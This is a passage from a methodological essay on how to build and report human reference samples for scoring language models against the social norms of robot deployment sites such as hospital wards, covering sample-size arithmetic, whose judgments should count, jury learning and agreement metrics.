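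Agreement also depended on how the question was asked. When people had to name requirements themselves, an average of 77% gave the most common one for a place, and agreement fell quickly for the less common ones. When another 100 people saw lists of possible requirements, more than 90% recognised the ones that belonged to the place, but they also accepted about half of those taken from other places. A checklist of norms for a ward could therefore produce high agreement partly because people accept anything that sounds reasonable. Including a few rules from other places would show how often they do this.

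If the robot uses a language model, a developer can put the corrected norms in its prompt. In Abrams and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 got nearly every item right once it had a list of norms. At a real site, getting the list is likely to be the difficult part.

### Before and after meeting the robot

Robot studies often use descriptions or videos, while people at a site meet the robot itself. Some people change their minds when they do, and a questionnaire completed beforehand would miss this. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) describes a method in which older adults help to design a robot's behaviour with the real robot present. One participant was enthusiastic about the study at first but became too distressed to continue once the robot was moving around.

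One withdrawal doesn't show how common such reactions are, but it shows how a site sample can become too favourable, since the people who dislike the robot most may leave before anyone asks for their ratings. Whole sites can also go missing, because a survey of only hospitals with working robots would miss those that had given them up. For Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, reporters contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi robots. Five confirmed that they still did, and the rest didn't reply.

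Ratings of videos may also miss problems that matter in daily work. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital watched ten videos of a robot and rated its behaviour from 1 to 5. Average acceptability was about 82% and differed little between crowded and uncrowded scenes. In the medical units that Mutlu and Forlizzi studied, traffic and clutter were among the main reasons for resistance to the robot. Perhaps a crowded corridor bothers people less on a screen because they don't have to get through it. But the two studies differ in robot, hospital and method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

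People's judgments of a robot may keep changing after they first meet it. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012), in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, ran a robot snack delivery service in a workplace for four months, and each employee could use it for two months. Employees came to treat the robot as more than a delivery person. Some were polite to it or protected it, and some became jealous. These reactions are the beginnings of norms about how to treat a robot, and a survey on the first day could not have measured them.

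None of this shows how much ratings of a described robot differ from ratings of the same robot in person. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same behaviours from a written description, on film and after meeting the robot. They would also need a comparison group that rated only the written description, several times. Without that group, they couldn't separate the effect of meeting the robot from the effect of answering again.

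### What 15 people can establish

None of the robot studies that scored language models, including Wachowiak and colleagues' and Wen and colleagues', reports using people at a deployment site as the reference sample. Such a study may not exist yet. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* has some of the necessary elements, since patients and informal caregivers at a geriatric care institution judged a robot that used a language model. Their feedback is valuable, but it concerns how useful and accurate the robot's answers were and doesn't provide an agreement score for norms. One caregiver, for example, complained that the robot responded to every question by sending people to reception.

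A first study of this kind would probably be small. Suppose 15 people on a ward rate a robot's behaviours from 0 to 9, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly the figure for Strimling and colleagues' ratings of human behaviour. The standard error of an average is then

2 / √15 ≈ 0.52 points.

For a sample this small, the 95% margin of error is about 2.14 standard errors, or 1.1 points. The same assumptions give the other results here:

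| Question about the ward | What 15 respondents can establish |
|---|---|
| What is the average rating of one behaviour? | The answer to within about 1.1 points |
| Does it differ from the average of a 40-person panel? | Yes, if the gap is more than about 1.2 points |
| Do seven nurses and eight patients disagree? | Yes, if their averages are more than about 2.2 points apart |
| What share of people approve, if 10 of the 15 do? | Somewhere between 42% and 85% |
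| Does anyone hold a view that 10% of people share? | There is a 21% chance that nobody in the sample does |

In the invented hospital example, the panel gave announcing arrival aloud a 7 and the ward gave it a 4. Fifteen people would be enough to detect that gap, but not to confirm the 1-point differences over entering a room whose door is ajar or blocking a corridor.

Small samples also make a model look less accurate. Even a model that predicted the ward's true averages perfectly would have a mean absolute error of about 0.4 points against 15 respondents because of sampling noise. A developer shouldn't reject a model for an error of that size, or choose one model over another because its error is 0.5 rather than 0.6.

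Correlations across many behaviours are less of a problem. If single-person reliability is between 0.33 and 0.51, as estimated earlier from Santy and colleagues' data, the average rating from 15 people has a reliability of 0.88 to 0.94. A model whose true correlation with the ward's ratings is 0.9 would then score about 0.85 to 0.87. So 15 people who each rate 50 behaviours can show fairly well whether a model ranks the behaviours correctly, even though the rating of any one behaviour is uncertain.

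The 15 people on the ward can also be a better reference than a much larger panel. If the panel's view of a behaviour differs from the ward's by more than about half a point, these 15 people will typically estimate the ward's view more accurately.

The calculation assumes that the 15 are a random sample from a large population, which is too pessimistic in one respect. If the question is only what the ward's 20 night nurses think, then 15 of them are most of the population, and the standard error falls to

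0.52 × √((20 − 15) / (20 − 1)) ≈ 0.26.

This doesn't help with patients and visitors, because new ones keep arriving.

In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because colleagues influence each other. Suppose the 15 come from three shifts of five people, and a fifth of the variation in ratings is between shifts. The sample is then only as informative as 15 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 8 independent people. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found their interviewees through snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other participants. This is practical in a hospital basement, but it tends to recruit people who know each other, and researchers can't calculate a trustworthy margin of error from it.

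### Pressure at work, new machines and the next site

Staff may not feel free to criticise a robot that their employer has paid for. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes a pilot led by a technology company on a Finnish neurological ward. Nurses learned to operate the robot remotely, and hospital managers took part in the discussions. Nurses in such a project might reasonably wonder who will read their answers, and might rate the robot more highly to please management.

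Anonymous questionnaires from an outside researcher should help, but anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small group. The study of the children's clinic used four focus groups with 12 staff in total. It omits their exact ages, genders, job titles and time in the job, details that could identify people in so small a group. The researchers acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to judge whom the 12 represent.

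Another difficulty is that there may be no norm to measure. A norm, as Bicchieri defines it, depends on what people believe others do and expect. Staff can't have such beliefs about robot-specific rules before the robot arrives, although they may extend existing rules to it, such as keeping trolleys out of doorways. A survey asking people in the Danish basement which lane the robots should use would have produced an average, but not evidence of a shared rule. Researchers could ask each person both what the robot should do and what most colleagues would say. If the guesses about colleagues vary widely, people's answers about the robot are still only individual opinions.

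For some time yet, developers will often need a standard before a site has had time to form one. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* counted 39 robotic systems in publications up to 2022 and found only seven in practical use. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* also notes that few hospital robots have had long trials in the field. Developers should therefore repeat the survey after the robot has been at the site for a few months.

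Ratings from one site may not apply at another. Staff in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study worked in the same hospital with the same robot and still reacted very differently. Pelikan and colleagues expect practices to differ in other towns. A developer who plans to sell a robot to many hospitals has to decide whether to question many people at one hospital or a few at each of several.

Suppose sites' true averages for a behaviour vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and individuals within a site vary by 2 points as before. If a developer surveys n people at each of m sites and uses the overall average to predict a new site, the typical error is

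√(1² + 1²/m + 2²/(mn)).

With 150 people at one site, the error is about 1.42 points. With the same total number of respondents spread over ten sites, 15 at each, it is 1.06. Surveying more sites can't bring the error below 1 point, because the new site has its own way of doing things. Asking 15 people at the new site would reduce the error to about 0.5.

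## Whose judgment counts when people at the site disagree

Developers can find out which norms hold at a site by surveying how many people follow a rule and expect others to follow it. But whose judgments a robot ought to satisfy is a moral question that a survey can't settle. Suppose everyone in a hospital knows that porters let senior doctors take the lift first. A developer could establish that this norm exists and still think it wrong for a robot to make a porter with a patient wait for a doctor who is going to lunch.

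Some disagreements disappear once people have the same information. Nurses who approve of a robot announcing its arrival may change their minds when they learn that it wakes patients. But staff, patients, visitors and passers-by often want different things, and then the developer has to decide whose view counts. There are four main answers.

### The majority decides

In practice, the most common judgment usually counts, though researchers seldom defend this choice. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure in machine learning, in which developers pay several people to label each example and treat the most common label as the truth. Abrams and colleagues similarly kept only the scenes in which the answer they expected won or tied the vote.

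The case for majority rule is that everyone counts once and nobody has to claim to know better than the others. If people care equally strongly, a robot that follows the majority also displeases as few of them as possible.

Gordon and colleagues object that the same minority can lose every vote, and note that governments guard against this with measures such as a second chamber of parliament. On a ward with 20 staff and eight patients, the staff would outvote the patients whenever the staff agreed, even on when a robot may enter the patients' rooms.

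Every alternative to majority rule gives someone the power to decide whose opinion matters more, and that person may be less fair than the majority. Majority rule doesn't avoid this danger, because someone still has to decide who gets a vote, and including visitors who come only once could change the result.

### Those who bear the consequences count for more

In September 2026, several delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. The runner who filmed them captioned the video "run route was crowded this morning", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). A runner can usually go around, but a blockage can be more serious for a wheelchair user. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study of public robots and people with mobility disabilities, cites interviews by Bennett and colleagues about a robot that blocked a kerb cut, the small ramp between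 road and pavement, and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the street.

Suppose 16 people who walk and 4 wheelchair users rate a robot that stops at a kerb cut. Those who walk each give it 7 out of 9, and the wheelchair users each give it 1. The average is 5.8, which is above the midpoint of 4.5. For the average to fall below the midpoint, each wheelchair user's rating would have to count almost three times as much as anyone else's. We can't tell from the ratings whether that weight is right, because it depends on how much worse it is to be stuck in traffic than to walk around a robot.

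Gordon and colleagues make a similar argument about software that detects abusive comments. They suggest giving women and Black people a larger say because they are common targets of online harassment. Another reason they give is that the people affected may know more. LGBTQ+ people, for example, may be better than others at recognising transphobic comments.

One objection is that protecting one group can harm another. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* cites the legal scholar Thomasen's warning that rules for public robots may help some people while limiting others' access to public space. Disabled people's interests can also conflict with one another. A ban on pavement robots would help a wheelchair user who needs a clear path, but might end deliveries to someone who can't leave home. Supporters of this answer can reply that developers should compare the harms in each case, and that a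 late meal is usually less serious than being stranded in a road. This reply is convincing for kerb cuts, but less so for a complete ban.

Developers can also easily confuse how strongly people object with how much they have at stake. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a retired professor who risked arrest to protest against the delivery robots in her neighbourhood. Her protest shows that she cares a great deal, but not that the robots harm her more than they harm her neighbours. If developers gave more weight to whoever objected most strongly, people would have a reason to exaggerate.

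### Trained practitioners set the standard

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, took this approach to robots for older people. Its standard came from researchers in transcultural nursing, the study of how to care for people from different cultures.

*Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) explains the procedure. The nursing researchers described everyday situations and how a robot should help in each, then revised the descriptions with roboticists. They turned these into guidelines and refined them using comments from independent experts and observations in care homes. Each guideline covers a situation and a cultural group, and includes an estimate of how likely it is to suit a member of that group. One guideline is that the robot should ask permission before entering anyone's bedroom.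 Another is that it should nod to an Indian resident by moving its head from side to side instead of up and down.

Practitioners have seen many more patients than any one patient or relative has. They can also set a standard before the robot arrives and consider people who cannot answer a survey. When the project tested its robot in care homes, it recruited only residents with enough cognitive ability, so people with severe dementia could not give their views.

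The main objection is that experts may stereotype a culture. Mansouri and Taylor (2023), in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?*, criticise roboticists for treating culture as nationality, which leaves out refugees, religious minorities and others who don't fit the national pattern. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, add that this approach hides differences within cultures. The CARESSES guidelines drew partly on Geert Hofstede's scores, which rank whole countries on traits such as individualism.

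The project uses a guideline only as the robot's first guess. For example, the robot might suggest a Bollywood film to an Indian resident. If the resident doesn't care for films, the robot becomes less likely to raise the subject again. Sgorbissa and colleagues write that the user always makes the final decision about what the robot does for them.

Some guesses do harm before anyone can correct them. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) includes a sample conversation with Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. The robot asks whether she would like it to call her Kyria Maria, a respectful form of address, but it has already hugged her without asking. She hugs it back in the script, though a real resident might not.

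The reply also works better in a private room than on a shared ward. If one patient wants the robot to announce itself in the corridor and another wants silence, the robot can't defer to both.

The care-home trial provides little evidence on whether the experts were right. Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, compared a robot that had the guidelines for the resident's culture with one that had more limited, generic knowledge. The generic robot might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling. After two weeks, the 12 residents with the first robot rated its cultural competence 22.4 out of 28 on average, and the 11 with the generic robot rated theirs 21.3. We estimate a margin of error of about 3 points for this difference, so the guidelines could have helped substantially or not at all. Both robots also learned residents'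 individual preferences in the second week, which may have narrowed the gap. After the first week, the averages were 20.8 and 19.5, with an even larger margin of error.

### Rights limit what local opinion can decide

Ng and Kasneci tested which people language models would have a robot help first. They don't think a robot should always follow local preferences. Even if most local people would want it to help a chief executive before a homeless patient, the patient may still have a right to equal treatment. They add that survey answers may reflect who holds power in a country rather than an informed consensus. They want companies and regulators to decide when to apply the same limits everywhere, when to adapt to local preferences and when to leave the decision to a person.

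Critics could object that people also disagree about rights, and that a company might impose its own society's values on everyone else. This objection is strongest when the company writes the list of rights itself, and much weaker when the limit comes from the country's own anti-discrimination law. The reason is that a robot would hardly show the country more respect by breaking that law to satisfy survey respondents.

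Leaving the decision to the language model isn't neutral either. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90% of the time. Without a policy, a patient's place in the queue could depend on which model the hospital bought.

Rights barely constrain most of what a robot does, such as how loudly it beeps, so they can set limits while one of the other answers settles each remaining question. A hospital might forbid discrimination whatever people think, let nurses decide what is medically safe, let wheelchair users veto behaviour that blocks ramps, and put the robot's voice to a vote. The difficulty is deciding which kind of question a behaviour raises. If the robot's announcements keep waking a patient, the patient may see them as a health problem even though a nurse sees them as a matter of taste.

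### Two wards with the same average

Averaging the ratings can hide the fact that there is a disagreement to settle. Suppose ten patients on each of two wards rate a robot that brings water into their room without asking first:

| | Ratings from 0 to 9 (all invented) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 |
| Ward 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 |

A model that answers 5 matches the average on both wards. Patients on ward 1 roughly hold that view. They don't mind much either way, so the robot can do whatever is most practical. On ward 2, nobody holds the average view, and a robot that always enters will upset half of the patients.

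Suppose the robot could instead leave the water outside the door, and that people who like one option dislike the other, so each person's two ratings add up to 10. If the robot uses the same option for everyone, the average rating is 5 on either ward. If it asks each patient once and remembers the answer, the average rises to 5.4 on ward 1 and to 8 on ward 2. The robot should therefore ask on ward 2, but the gain on ward 1 hardly justifies the interruption.

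This solution works because each patient can have a different rule for their own room. In a corridor, everyone hears the same announcement, so the developer has to find an alternative that both sides accept, perhaps a light instead of a voice, or choose between the two sides.

### Four ways to score a model

The developer also has to decide how disagreement should affect the model's agreement score. In these formulas, m is the model's rating of a behaviour, r is the average rating from everyone asked, and r_g is the average rating from group g.

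- To score against the mean, use the mean absolute error, the average of |m − r| over the behaviours.
- To score against the majority answer, turn every rating into a verdict, for example "acceptable" if it is above 4.5. The score is the share of behaviours on which the model's verdict matches the majority's.
- To score against the full distribution, use Santurkar and colleagues' resemblance score, 1 − W / (N − 1), where W is the distance between the model's spread of answers and people's on a scale with N points.
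- To score against the worst-served group, average |m − r_g| over the behaviours for each group separately, and report the largest result.

In the kerb-cut example, 16 people rated the robot's behaviour 7 and four wheelchair users rated it 1. Here is how three models would score on that one behaviour:

| Scoring target | Model answers 7 | Model answers 5.8 | Model answers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (error, lower is better) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
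| Majority answer | Match | Match | No match |
| Full distribution (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Worst-served group (error, lower is better) | 6 | 4.8 | 3 |

Each model ranks first or ties for first on at least one measure, so a developer who chose the scoring target after seeing the results could make any of them look best.

The mean and the majority answer are easy to understand, but both can hide a small group's strong objection. Gordon and colleagues cite an analysis of software that detects toxic comments. The software's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the analysis properly accounted for minority labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

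The full distribution preserves the disagreement. A model would get a perfect score of 1 if it predicted 80% of answers at 7 and 20% at 1. But Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution doesn't show who disagrees or why. The four low ratings would look the same if they came from four walkers who simply dislike robots.

Scoring against the worst-served group shows who disagrees, provided the developer chose the right groups. It is also the measure most sensitive to noise. If individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average from four people has a standard error of 1 point. With ten groups of that size, one will probably appear badly served even if the model suits them all equally. The developer should therefore choose the groups in advance and recruit enough people from each.

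A low error for every group still doesn't guarantee that the robot treats everyone well. A model could predict perfectly that wheelchair users hate blocked kerb cuts, and the robot could go on blocking them because the average is acceptable. To protect the worst-off group, the robot needs a rule for choosing actions, such as picking the one whose lowest group rating is highest:

max (over actions) of min (over groups) r_g(action).

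Suppose the robot could stop a few metres further on, which walkers rate 5 and wheelchair users rate 6. The overall average there would be 5.2, compared with 5.8 at the kerb cut, so a robot that maximised the average would still stop at the kerb cut. Under the rule above, it would move on, because the lowest group rating would be 5 instead of 1. But the rule can let a small group with a mild complaint block a large benefit to everyone else, so it suits questions of access and safety better than questions of taste.

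### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues built in 2022 to detect toxic comments, requires the developer to state openly whose judgments count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people, with 17,280 raters in all. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

The method works as follows:

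1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political views.
2. The system randomly picks raters who fit each seat and predicts how each would rate a new comment. It does this much as a film website predicts what a customer will like, from the person's past ratings, the groups they belong to and the content of the comment.
3. It averages the 12 predictions, then repeats the process with many other juries of the same composition.
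4. It reports the median of those averages, and how often the juries disagreed about the verdict.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people as the original pool of raters. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's verdicts. Predictions for individual jurors had a mean absolute error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave one answer for everybody.

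The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose nurses rate a robot's announcements 7 and patients rate them 3. A jury of five nurses and seven patients gives an average of 4.7, just above the midpoint. Replacing one nurse with a patient lowers the average to 4.3 and reverses the verdict. The developer then knows that the verdict depends more on how the seats are allocated than on anything the two groups agree on.

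Jury learning doesn't settle who should be on the jury. Gordon and colleagues say that this is the developer's responsibility, and they describe the method as progress when someone well-intentioned uses it. A hospital that wanted approval for its robot could fill the jury with managers. Patients could at least see the jury's makeup and object to it, which is harder when the choice is hidden in how a company recruited its raters. The jurors also never see the case. The system predicts what they would say, and taking the median of many juries doesn't help if the predictions are wrong in the same way about most members of a group.

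A single ward has nothing like 17,280 raters, but it doesn't need them, because the developer can ask people there directly. The useful part of the method for robots is the explicit choice of seats. If s_g is the share of seats for group g, the standard for a behaviour is

Σ (over g) s_g × r_g.

This looks like the formula for reweighting a panel to match a ward, but here the shares reflect a judgment about who should count rather than who is actually on the ward.

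Developers can now have a language model simulate the jurors, without any raters. But Occhipinti et al. and Wang et al. found that models often misrepresent people's attitudes when asked to answer for them. A simulated jury could appear diverse while mostly repeating the model's own answer.

### What to report with an agreement score

For readers to see whose norms a score measures, a report should state:

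- the population whose judgments the researchers wanted to use as the standard, and why they chose it;
- who actually answered, including how many people from each relevant group, their relation to the robot, and who was missing;
- where, when and in what language they answered, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they had met the robot;
- the exact question, including whether it asked what is acceptable, what is best or what colleagues would say;
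- which people and scenarios the researchers excluded, and whether they dropped any scenarios because of the answers;
- how they combined conflicting answers, including any extra weight for some groups, and who chose the weights;
- any behaviours that rights, law or professional rules settled regardless of the ratings;
- how much people disagreed, and the model's score against each group as well as against everyone;
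- which model they tested, and whether they used an own-judgment prompt or a prediction prompt.

Publishing the individual answers would be even better, because other researchers could then apply a different scoring target or different weights. On a small ward, those answers might reveal who said what. If so, averages for each group are a reasonable substitute.

The most important details fit in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We asked 14 nurses and eight patients on one surgical ward, in English, how acceptable they found 40 robot behaviours, two weeks after the robot arrived. No visitors, cleaners or night staff took part. We asked the model for its own judgment, and its average error was 0.9 points against all 22 people, counted equally, 0.6 against the nurses and 1.6 against the patients." A reader given only the 0.9 would not know that the model fits the nurses much better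 than the patients.
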